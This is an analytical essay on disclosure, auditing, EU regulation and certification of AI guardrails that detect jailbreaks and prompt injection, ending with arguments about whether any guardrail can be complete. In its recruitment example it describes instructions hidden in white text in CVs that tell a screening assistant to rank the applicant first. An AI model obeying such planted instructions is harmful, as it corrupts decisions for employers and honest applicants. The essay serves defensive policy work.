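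An auditor could leak what it learns. Leaked test results would embarrass the vendor but give attackers little help. Leaked working attacks would be dangerous until the vendor fixed the flaws they exploit, and leaked model weights could do lasting damage. Auditors should therefore hold as little as the job requires, and there are technical ways to check a product without taking copies. Vendors already accept some risk of leaks from their own employees and contractors, so the risk from an auditor should be judged by how much it adds.

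### Unfixed flaws

Software companies already have a compromise for unfixed flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets an agreed period to fix it, often 90 days, and the finder then publishes. The delay keeps the information from most attackers while it is most dangerous. The deadline matters because someone else may already have found the flaw and because, as CERIAS points out, trying to suppress a known flaw generally doesn't work for long.

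British authorities want to extend this practice to AI safeguards. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explores how that could work. According to Professional Security, the two bodies have suggested principles for programmes that pay people to report bypasses and for programmes that simply accept reports. Their definition of safeguards, quoted in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), covers guardrails because it includes "external tools like auxiliary classifiers".

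A guardrail vendor would need to adapt the process, because it is hard to tell when a detector's flaw is fixed. If a tester reports a type of attack that the product usually misses, the vendor could first tell deployers how to protect themselves, perhaps with a stricter setting or human approval for certain actions. It could then retrain the detector and let the tester try new variations. A report published afterward could describe the problem, the affected versions and the catch rates before and after the fix, but leave out the text of any working attack.

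Swire doubted that a company could privately warn thousands of authorised people about a flaw without hackers finding out. A vendor with many customers should therefore assume that its warning will spread, and describe the protective step in more detail than it describes the attack.

Many AI companies aren't ready to receive vulnerability reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36% of 264 vendors offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that developers of leading models can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Benchmark clauses could make this worse for guardrails, since a customer that reports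 a flaw may not be free to publish its test results after the fix.

Coordinated disclosure also deals mainly with flaws that outsiders find. A vendor that finds a weakness through its own testing faces no deadline unless a law or contract sets one, because no outsider is waiting to publish. Swire's 2006 article proposed a two-level system for a similar problem, breaches of personal data. Companies would notify individuals directly about serious breaches and report lesser ones to an agency such as the FTC. A guardrail vendor could likewise warn deployers about weaknesses that need action and report the rest to a regulator in confidence.

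Some attacks work against many products. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes broad jailbreaks of leading models as coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs. The same would be true of an attack that got past several companies' guardrails. If the first vendor to fix it published the details immediately, it would expose its competitors' customers, so someone would have to notify all the vendors and set a common date for disclosure.

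## What does EU law let deployers, auditors and regulators see?

The EU's AI Act gives regulators wide access to the records behind high-risk AI systems, and it gives the organisations that use those systems some accuracy figures. The Act does little for a bank that buys a guardrail for its chatbot, because usually neither the chatbot nor the guardrail is high-risk. A guardrail vendor has to share information mainly when its product becomes part of someone else's high-risk system, and the details depend on a contract. That duty won't apply until December 2027.

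### When the Act applies to a guardrail vendor

Most duties in the Act fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the amended Act). A trained detector easily fits this definition, but a handwritten list of banned words probably doesn't. Most guardrail vendors are therefore providers of AI systems, but that status brings few duties unless the system is high-risk.

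An AI system can count as high-risk under the Act if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts, can also count as high-risk if an outside body has to check the product before it goes on sale.

Screening a chatbot's messages isn't on the Annex III list, but the list does include systems meant to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of persons" at work. That doesn't cover a product that monitors an AI agent for malicious instructions, but it might cover one that scores employees on how riskily they use a chatbot.

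A guardrail could also count as a "safety component". Article 3(14) of the AI Act defines this as a component that "fulfils a safety function" for a product or AI system, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or their property. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, added that a component has a safety function if its purpose is to protect people's health, safety or property. A filter that stops a medical chatbot from recommending a fatal dose probably meets this definition, but one that stops a recruitment tool from discriminating doesn't, because discrimination violates people's rights without endangering their health or property.

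The EU AI Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from the provider's "promotional or sales materials". A vendor that advertises its filter as protecting patients therefore makes it much more likely that the filter will count as a safety component.

A safety component is high-risk only if it is part of a regulated product that must be checked by a third party, or if it helps run critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. A guardrail on an agent that manages a power grid could qualify, but one on a bank's chatbot almost certainly wouldn't.

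### The written agreement and the trade secret clause

A guardrail that isn't high-risk itself can still be part of a high-risk system. Under Article 25(4), the provider of that system and its supplier must "by written agreement, specify the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" to enable the provider "to fully comply" with the Act (European Commission, *Article 25*). Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

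The provider and the guardrail vendor must have a contract, but the Act doesn't list what the vendor has to hand over. The provider could argue that it needs the guardrail's error rates to describe how accurate and robust its own system is. The vendor could reply that the provider can test the finished system itself.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes a list of information that a supplier might share to reduce this uncertainty. The list covers the product's average performance, how performance varies between settings, how the supplier tested it, what makes performance worse, and which vulnerabilities the supplier knows of. It also covers serious incidents at other customers. For a guardrail, that could include an attack that succeeded elsewhere, which a provider couldn't discover from its own traffic.

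Schnurr would let a provider request more information about a component the more it affects the risks of the whole system. This would favour requests to guardrail vendors, since customers buy guardrails to reduce risk. But he would limit the duty to share information to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they clearly knew about and had accepted such a use.

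Microsoft, which sells guardrails, was among the companies that gave support or input to the project, though the views are Schnurr's own. He defends the limits mainly by arguing, reasonably, that a supplier facing vague or excessive demands may refuse to serve high-risk customers at all, including developers of medical tools. But an easy opt-out could have the same effect if the best guardrail vendors used it.

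The Act's trade secret clause is narrower than vendors might expect. Article 25(5) provides that "Paragraphs 2 and 3 are without prejudice to" the protection of trade secrets, confidential business information and intellectual property, but it doesn't mention paragraph 4, which requires the written agreement.

This may be a drafting mistake. Paragraph 3 only determines when a product's manufacturer counts as the provider of an AI safety component, so it doesn't require anyone to share secrets. But legislators left the clause unchanged when they amended paragraphs 2 and 4 in 2026, which makes a simple oversight somewhat less likely.

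A vendor can still cite Recital 88, part of the Act's preamble, which indicates that sharing information shouldn't compromise a supplier's trade secrets. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. The word "necessary" in paragraph 4 also limits what a provider can request. A vendor could probably refuse to hand over its detector's weights on these grounds, because a provider can document its system without them. It would have more trouble withholding a miss rate just by calling it a trade secret.

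The strongest disclosure duty is in paragraph 2, which applies when a customer turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a product that monitors chatbot traffic to rank employees. Once the high-risk rules apply, wording that the Omnibus added will require the original provider to tell the customer about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". Both would be very useful to guardrail buyers, but the trade secret clause does apply here, and the vendor can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

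### Accuracy figures, documents and logs

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. The instructions must state the level of accuracy deployers can expect, the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 also requires them to include the accuracy levels and metrics. The instructions must also describe known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups of people.

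The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number. Official technical standards should eventually help define that level. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Providers can therefore choose a metric that makes their product look good, much as guardrail vendors do now.

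The public will also be able to read many of these instructions. Providers of most Annex III systems must register them in a largely public EU database and upload the instructions, except for uses such as policing and border control. EU legislators evidently didn't consider an overall accuracy figure for these systems too secret or too dangerous to publish. But that figure describes the whole system and needn't reveal anything about the guardrail inside it.

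Regulators get much more detail than deployers. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that includes the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, signed and dated test reports, and any third-party tools the provider used. The provider also has to document "the relevance of the different parameters", which could reasonably include a guardrail's threshold. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The provider keeps the documents for ten years and doesn't have to show them to its customers.

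High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A hosted guardrail runs on the vendor's server, so its logs may be outside the provider's and deployer's control. Schnurr identifies this as a practical problem for any component that a provider accesses over the internet. The Act also doesn't require logs to include scores, so a record that the guardrail blocked a message might be enough.

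### What authorities can inspect

Each EU country appoints market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 74* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give these authorities full access to documentation and to training, validation and test data, as far as they need it for their work. Under Article 21, the authorities can also request logs.

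Source code is a last resort. An authority has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

- It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- It has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. Annex VII lets it examine the provider's data sets and run its own tests. If every other reasonable method fails, it can also inspect the trained model and its parameters, subject to trade secret law. A guardrail vendor whose own product needed this check could therefore have to show the notified body its detector's weights.

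Authorities also have some powers over AI systems that aren't high-risk, because Article 74 extends the EU's general market surveillance regulation to every AI system under the Act. That regulation lets authorities require documents from companies, buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act lets them use the sampling power remotely, so an inspector could open an account with a guardrail vendor under another name and run a black-box test. But inspectors can use these powers only to enforce the law, and a guardrail that misses 40% of attacks may not violate any rule.

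Authorities must keep whatever they obtain confidential. *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) specifically protects trade secrets and source code, though authorities can still issue warnings. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion protects vendors, but it would also make it harder for an authority to build a record of how different guardrails perform over the years.

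### A recruiter's screening assistant

Suppose a software developer sells an assistant that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Annex III covers systems that "analyse and filter job applications", so the assistant is high-risk. The developer has added a specialist vendor's guardrail to catch instructions hidden in CVs, such as a command in white text to rank the applicant first. A recruiter buys the finished assistant.

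In a year, the recruiter receives 10,000 CVs, of which 50 contain hidden instructions. The guardrail misses 15 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,950 honest CVs, or about 100. Even if each of these 115 errors spoiled a ranking that would otherwise have been right, the assistant's overall accuracy would fall by only 1.15 percentage points. An overall accuracy figure of 89% wouldn't show the recruiter that the guardrail had missed 30% of the CVs with hidden instructions or wrongly flagged about 100 honest applicants.

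The table shows what each party could demand under the AI Act once the high-risk rules apply.

| Who is asking | From the assistant's developer | From the guardrail vendor |
|---|---|---|
| **The recruiter** | Instructions with accuracy figures, known risks and, where relevant, help with reading the logs | Nothing |
| **The developer** | Not applicable | Whatever the written agreement specifies |
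| **A notified body** | Nothing | Nothing |
| **The market surveillance authority** | Documents, data sets, logs and, on the two conditions, source code | Documents and samples under its general powers |
| **A rejected applicant** | The instructions in the EU database | Nothing |

The recruiter relies on the guardrail every day but has no claim against the vendor. It could ask the developer for the guardrail's error rates, but the developer may have promised the vendor to keep them confidential. The recruiter would have a better argument if the errors were a known circumstance that reduced the assistant's accuracy, because the instructions must disclose such circumstances. A rejected applicant can ask the recruiter to explain the assistant's role in the decision, a right similar to the one in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. That explanation doesn't have to include the guardrail's error rates.

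For recruitment and most other Annex III uses, a notified body can't demand anything, because the provider assesses its own system under a procedure "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 43*). The provider checks its own quality management and documentation, then declares that the assistant complies. No outsider has to see the guardrail's test results before the assistant goes on sale.

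The market surveillance authority can see far more, but it may have trouble obtaining the guardrail's code. Article 74 refers to the source code "of the high-risk AI system". The guardrail is arguably part of that system, but the developer doesn't have the guardrail's code to hand over. A careful developer would therefore require the vendor, in their written agreement, to answer regulators directly.

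Schnurr similarly suggests that the vendor could send very sensitive information, such as vulnerabilities, to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the customer. He points out that Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for either arrangement. The vendor and customer could agree in their contract to use a third party, but official guidance would have to explain when reporting to an authority satisfies the vendor's duty to the customer.

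If the recruiter builds the assistant itself by adapting a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must make a written agreement with the guardrail vendor. But it also takes on the testing, documentation and legal responsibility, which is a heavy burden for a small firm that only wants to know the guardrail's miss rate.

### Without the high-risk label

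If the recruiter uses the same model and guardrail in a chatbot that tells applicants about office hours and holiday allowances, most of the rights no longer apply, because this use isn't on the Annex III list.

| | Screening assistant | Information chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy figures for the deployer** | Required | Not required |
| **Written agreement with the guardrail vendor** | Required | Not required |
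| **Technical documentation and test reports** | Required | Not required |
| **Logs kept for six months** | Required, if under the company's control | Not required |
| **Regulator's access to data sets and source code** | Yes, with conditions on code | No |
| **Regulator's general market surveillance powers** | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot must still make clear to users that it is an AI system. Other laws may also apply, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. But the AI Act does not require the guardrail vendor to give the recruiter any error rates.

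That seems proportionate for a chatbot that answers questions about holidays. Schnurr warns that without firm limits, duties meant for high-risk systems could spread to the whole market for digital services. But a system's risk category doesn't always match the damage it could do. An agent that pays a company's invoices isn't on the Annex III list, although the company could lose a lot of money if a guardrail misses one planted instruction.

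A provider can sometimes decide that its own system isn't high-risk, even though Annex III lists the system's use. This exception applies if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider documents its assessment and registers the system, and an authority can ask to see the reasoning. The exception almost certainly wouldn't cover the CV-ranking assistant, because it doesn't apply to systems that profile people.

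Banks have another way to get the same information. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. If a technology service supports a critical or important function at a financial firm, the Act requires the contract to give the firm and its supervisor rights to access, inspect and audit the supplier. A guardrail on a payment agent might count as supporting such a function, but one on a general help chatbot probably wouldn't. The bank would still have to decide which tests to run.

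### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason was the delay in the technical standards. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 as the date for the full roll-out.

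| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| **2 August 2025** | Confidentiality duties for authorities and rules for notified bodies |
| **2 August 2026** | Most of the rest of the Act, including general market surveillance powers |
| **2 December 2027** | High-risk rules for Annex III uses such as recruitment, including the written agreement |
| **2 August 2028** | High-risk rules for AI in products under EU safety law |

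As of December 2026, neither the recruiter nor the developer could use the rights in the example. Those rights may never apply to some systems. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer that starts selling its screening assistant in November 2027 could keep selling the same version without ever declaring its accuracy. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Act doesn't specify whether replacing a guardrail counts as a significant change.

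### Trade agreements and claims of secrecy

The final rule on source code is stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which would have let authorities see the code on a reasoned request if they needed it to assess whether a system complied. Legislators later added the condition that other tests must have failed first.

Kristina Irion, who studies digital trade law at the University of Amsterdam, has warned that source code clauses in trade agreements can restrict governments' access to code and weaken accountability. The EU's agreements with Japan and the UK, for example, generally forbid each side from demanding the source code of software owned by the other side's companies. Both agreements contain exceptions, including for some court proceedings, but they still give the EU a reason to keep its regulators' powers narrow.

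This probably matters less for guardrails than for older kinds of software. Most of a detector's behaviour comes from its weights, so an inspector would learn little about which attacks it misses by reading the surrounding code, and more by running 10,000 test messages. The code could still contain something important, such as a rule that skips very long messages, like the undisclosed function in New York's DNA program.

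Another criticism is that companies will claim secrecy too broadly and so weaken enforcement. A provider could mark every test report as a trade secret and dispute whether each request was "strictly necessary". An authority with few technical staff might then settle for less information than it needs.

Article 78 is best read as governing what authorities do with information after they receive it, not as letting a company withhold information because it is secret. The article also protects the effective implementation of the Act, including inspections and audits, and Recital 167 lists that aim alongside trade secrets. A company that used confidentiality to block an inspection would be ignoring that part of the article.

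In theory, this reply is convincing for regulators, but it doesn't help deployers, because an authority that reads a vendor's test results generally can't share them. The recruiter might learn that its guardrail was unreliable only if the authority issued a warning or took the assistant off the market.

### Evidence after an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people another way to obtain failure data. It covers software, including AI systems, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date. Manufacturers of defective components can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so a guardrail vendor can be held directly liable.

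Suppose a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the guardrail misses it, and a user who follows the advice ends up in hospital and sues the guardrail vendor. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as test results on medical questions or reports of similar failures. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect any trade secrets it covers, for example by limiting who may read the documents.

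If the vendor doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the guardrail was defective. The vendor can rebut the presumption, and the user still has to show that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A court will also presume a defect if she proves that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, so a breach of the AI Act's accuracy or robustness requirements could help her case.

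Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss of personal files and other non-professional data. A bank can't use it to recover money that its agent sent to a thief. The applicant the screening assistant wrongly rejected can't use it either, because the directive doesn't cover the loss of a job opportunity.

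Even a successful claimant may not be able to share what she learns, because a court protecting the vendor's secrets can keep the evidence from the vendor's other customers. The directive could still change how vendors behave before anyone gets hurt, since a vendor that knows a court may order it to produce its test results has a good reason to fix the failures they reveal. But it also has a reason not to look for failures, because a court can only order it to disclose evidence it already has.

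## What do security certification schemes publish, and what do they keep confidential?

Governments have certified firewalls, smart cards and encryption products for decades without publishing the source code. A laboratory examines the confidential material, and buyers get a public description of what the laboratory checked and whether the product passed. These schemes show that outsiders can inspect a vendor's secrets without disclosing them. However, they mostly check whether a product has the functions its vendor describes, so they provide much less information about how often a detector makes mistakes.

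### How a product gets a Common Criteria certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Around 30 countries recognise certificates issued under it. The process has four steps:

1. The vendor writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should resist and the security functions it claims to have. The vendor can start from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.
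2. The vendor chooses how thorough the evaluation will be, on a scale from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels the laboratory sees more of the design, including source code.
3. A licensed laboratory, which the vendor pays, checks the documents, repeats some of the vendor's tests, runs its own and looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It records the work in an evaluation technical report.
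4. A certification body, usually part of the government, reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate with a certification report.

The security target and the certification report are public, although the vendor may publish a "lite" security target that leaves out proprietary details. The evaluation technical report, which contains the detailed test results, stays confidential. Buyers therefore learn what the laboratory checked and whether the product passed, but not how close it came to failing. A vendor whose product is doing badly can usually fix it or withdraw without a public record.

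In 2018 a laboratory evaluated a Panda Security product that works somewhat like a hosted guardrail. It records how other applications behave and classifies them with help from Panda's web services. According to the public report by Spain's certification body, the Centro Criptológico Nacional, the product got a "PASS" on every component of EAL2 and on an additional component for handling reported flaws.

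A pass at EAL2 means that the product's functions worked as described when the laboratory tested them and that the product resisted attackers with basic skills. EAL2 doesn't require measuring what share of malicious programs a detector catches, so a product that misses 5% and one that misses 40% could both pass. Some commercial test laboratories measure detection rates, but outside this scheme.

A certificate may not cover what a buyer wants to know. Exabeam's Security Management Platform, which searches a company's records for signs of attack, held a US certificate in the category "Network Device" from 2019 to 2021, according to sec-certs, a database of security certificates. The requirements for that category cover features such as administrator logins, encrypted connections and secure updates. These matter because an attacker who takes over a monitoring product can switch off its alerts,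 but they don't show whether the product detects attacks.

### Encryption has right answers

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs a product's encryption. An accredited laboratory tests the module and sends its report to a programme run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which issues the certificate. The public can see the certificate, which version of the module it covers, and a "security policy" that describes the module's functions and approved settings. The source code and the laboratory's report remain confidential.

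A pass-or-fail verdict suits encryption well because a laboratory can give the module a known key and message and compare the output with the only correct answer. Guardrails rarely have a single correct answer, since people disagree about which messages are harmful, and even a very good detector gets some clear cases wrong.

FIPS certification applies to one version at a time, so when a vendor repairs a flaw, the new version may need another review. Modules have sometimes waited more than a year for one. A US agency that must use certified encryption may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

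### What the laboratories missed

In 2010 the German security firm SySS unlocked encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Kingston and Verbatim without knowing the passwords. The program that checked the password always sent the drive the same unlocking signal. The drives were certified under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. NIST replied that the fault seemed to be in the software that authorised decryption, which was outside the certified module. That may well have been correct, but buyers wanted protection for their files, not just for one component. A guardrail vendor could create the same problem by having its login system certified but not its detector.

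In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found a more serious failure. Security chips from Infineon generated weak encryption keys, so an attacker could sometimes work out a private key from the public one. The chips were certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

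The laboratories could examine Infineon's confidential design. The researchers had no source code and found the flaw by studying large numbers of keys the chips produced. They argued that secrecy had delayed the discovery, which let more faulty chips reach customers. The case is good evidence that confidential inspection shouldn't replace outside black-box tests.

Defenders of certification answer that no certificate promises a flawless product. The laboratory has limited time to check the claims in the security target against attackers of a stated skill. Defenders also say that laboratories make vendors fix many weaknesses before the product goes on sale. This is probably true, but outsiders can't count those fixes because the reports are confidential.

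Public certificates are also useful after a failure. sec-certs records which certificates refer to others, so someone who learns of a faulty chip can look for certified products that contain it.

### Who learns about a flaw in a certified product

The EU's own scheme, the EUCC, is based on Common Criteria and has applied since February 2025 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Vendors can't assess their own products, and certificates should last no more than five years. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes each certificate and certification report, the versions covered, and whether the certificate is in force, suspended, withdrawn or expired.

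After certification, the vendor must still publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, record each potential vulnerability and analyse its impact. If a vulnerability probably means the product no longer conforms to its certificate, the vendor must report it. Under the regulation as adopted in 2024, different audiences receive different amounts of detail.

| Audience | What it learns |
|---|---|
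| **Certification body** | The flaw's impact, possible fixes and, where applicable, how an attacker could exploit it |
| **National authority** | The impact and the changes needed, without the means of exploitation unless it investigates |
| **Other national authorities and ENISA** | The relevant parts of what the first authority received |
| **Purchasers** | Any suspension of the certificate and the reasons, except parts that are sensitive or would create a security risk |
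| **Public** | The suspension notice and, after a certificate is withdrawn, any flaw that is both publicly known and fixed |

A suspension normally lasts up to 42 days, and an authority can extend it to a year in total. If the vendor can't fix a flaw that attackers could exploit, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. National authorities re-examine at least 4% of certificates each year.

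A guardrail vendor could easily copy this arrangement by giving working examples of a new attack to the certification body but not to deployers. Deployers wouldn't want the vendor to copy the EUCC's rule on notifying purchasers, though, because that duty depends on a suspension. A vendor that avoids suspension may not have to tell purchasers about the flaw under this rule.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

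Common Criteria certification is usually voluntary, and vendors seek it because some customers demand it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets mandatory security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*. A product's class determines who has to check it.

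| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| **Default** | Most software | The vendor |
| **Important, Class I** | Password managers, antivirus software, security event monitoring | The vendor, if it fully applies official standards. Otherwise an outside body |
| **Important, Class II** | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | An outside body |
| **Critical** | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme if the Commission requires it |

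The Act makes an exception for free and open-source software in the two "important" classes. The vendor can assess its own product if it publishes the technical documentation, so public scrutiny takes the place of an outside assessor.

The Act's main requirements concern the security of the product itself. For example, a firewall's maker must ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates, but the Act sets no minimum share of attacks that the firewall must block. Technical standards will add detail. The European standards body ETSI has drafted one for this class of product, *Cybersecurity requirements for firewalls, intrusion detection and/or prevention systems* (2026).

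One part of the Act already applies. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA through a shared platform, whose launch Markovic (2026) covered in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The national team can delay passing a report on if wider sharing would be dangerous. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which is the most useful requirement for a deployer.

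It isn't clear what a guardrail vendor would have to report. The deployer in the earlier example misses 50 hostile requests a day at its more sensitive setting, and treating each one as an exploited vulnerability would overwhelm the authorities with reports. A reusable technique that defeats the detector almost every time looks much more like an ordinary software vulnerability. It would help if the Commission clarified which failures vendors must report.

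The Act's confidentiality article, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in full, closely resembles the AI Act's. Both protect trade secrets and source code but do not allow a vendor to refuse an inspection on grounds of secrecy.

### Do these rules cover guardrails?

The Act doesn't name AI guardrails in any of its classes. A product's class depends on its "core functionality", according to the recitals of a 2025 Commission regulation posted on the Europalov website. A prompt-injection filter inspects traffic to an application and blocks attacks, so an authority could reasonably treat it as a firewall or intrusion prevention system. A filter for insults has no security function and would probably fall into the default class. A monitoring product that collects security records and raises alerts resembles the event monitoring systems in Class I.

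Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a product depends even more on how the vendor delivers it than on what it does. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidance of July 2026, under which software that runs remotely for users regularly falls outside the Act. But if a customer installs a product that needs the vendor's server to perform one of its functions, the server's software counts as part of the product. Sorena's *Remote data processing solutions* quotes the definition of remote data processing, which covers software that the manufacturer designed or took responsibility for.

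| How the vendor supplies the guardrail | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| **Software that the deployer installs and runs** | Covered |
| **An installed gateway that sends messages to the vendor's server for classification** | Covered, including the server's software |
| **A service on the vendor's server, with nothing to install** | Usually not covered |

A bank that installed a detector would therefore be entitled to a warning if an exploited vulnerability affected it, while a bank that used the same detector by sending messages to the vendor's server might have to rely on its contract. Many commercial guardrails are hosted this way, so this is a large gap.

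### A certificate for a moving target

Certificates specify the exact product version. The Centro Criptológico Nacional's report on one web application firewall, for example, applies to version 3.6.3.758. If a guardrail vendor retrained its detector every month and a laboratory took six months to evaluate each version, customers would already be six updates past the certified version when the certificate was issued.

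The EU amended the EUCC in December 2025 to define which changes need a new evaluation. A "major change" is one that may reduce the assurance the certificate expresses (EUR-Lex, 2025). Retraining a detector could easily meet that definition, because a model that learns to catch one kind of attack can get worse at catching another. If every update needs a costly evaluation, a vendor may delay updates to keep its certificate, which would leave deployers less safe.

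Measuring error rates again after each update would be faster, but it takes a lot of test items. Suppose an update raises the miss rate from m₁ to m₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory needs about this many different attacks for each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [m₁(1 − m₁) + m₂(1 − m₂)] / (m₂ − m₁)²

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 attack messages in each test, which software can send quickly. Finding enough new attacks every month would be harder, and they need to be new because a vendor could tune its product to old ones.

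Detection can also get worse when the product stays the same, because attackers change their methods. Under the amended EUCC, a change in threats can lead to a reassessment of an unchanged product, after which the certification body confirms, extends or withdraws the certificate (EUR-Lex). This rule fits guardrails well, though they would need reassessment much more often than smart cards do.

### Can any fixed set of guardrails be complete?

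Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, argues that certifying a guardrail once is never enough. His article *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in May 2026, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement about numbers. He told NIST that some prompt can always get past any finite set of guardrails.

Vassilev's preprint treats a guardrail as a checker that accepts proofs about forbidden prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. For any number n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

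Now suppose the checker could prove the statement for one of them. A short program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found that prompt, then output it. The program's length would be a constant c plus the bits needed to write down n, or roughly

c + log₂ n,

which is less than n when n is large. A program shorter than n bits would then output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction. So there are true statements about forbidden prompts that the checker can't prove.

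The argument establishes less than Vassilev concludes. The unprovable statement is about a prompt's complexity, but a guardrail can block a prompt without measuring its complexity. The search program also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes that something can already recognise them. A guardrail that blocks every message would stop every attack, though it would be too restrictive to sell.

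*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a guardrail can block everything forbidden and nothing else if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable when some algorithm always gives the right answer about whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that would take a harmful action when run is not, and any guardrail for it will make infinitely many errors.

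Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of real traffic. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum average error rate. They also show that if outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guardrail exists in principle, because a finite list could contain every forbidden text. Vassilev extends his theorem to models with limited context and observes that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt. That observation is correct, but it concerns limited resources and doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

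Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof, since testers have repeatedly found ways around the guardrails they attacked. He recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage when one fails. NIST also wants organisations to abandon "one and done" security. A certificate that a guardrail "prevents jailbreaks" would therefore mislead buyers, even if the laboratory found no successful attack.

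Amer and colleagues suggest writing each requirement as a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and adversary. For example, a certificate could show that version 4.2 of a product missed 8% of attacks in June when testers had 20 hours to find them. A buyer would know what the figure covered and when it was becoming outdated.

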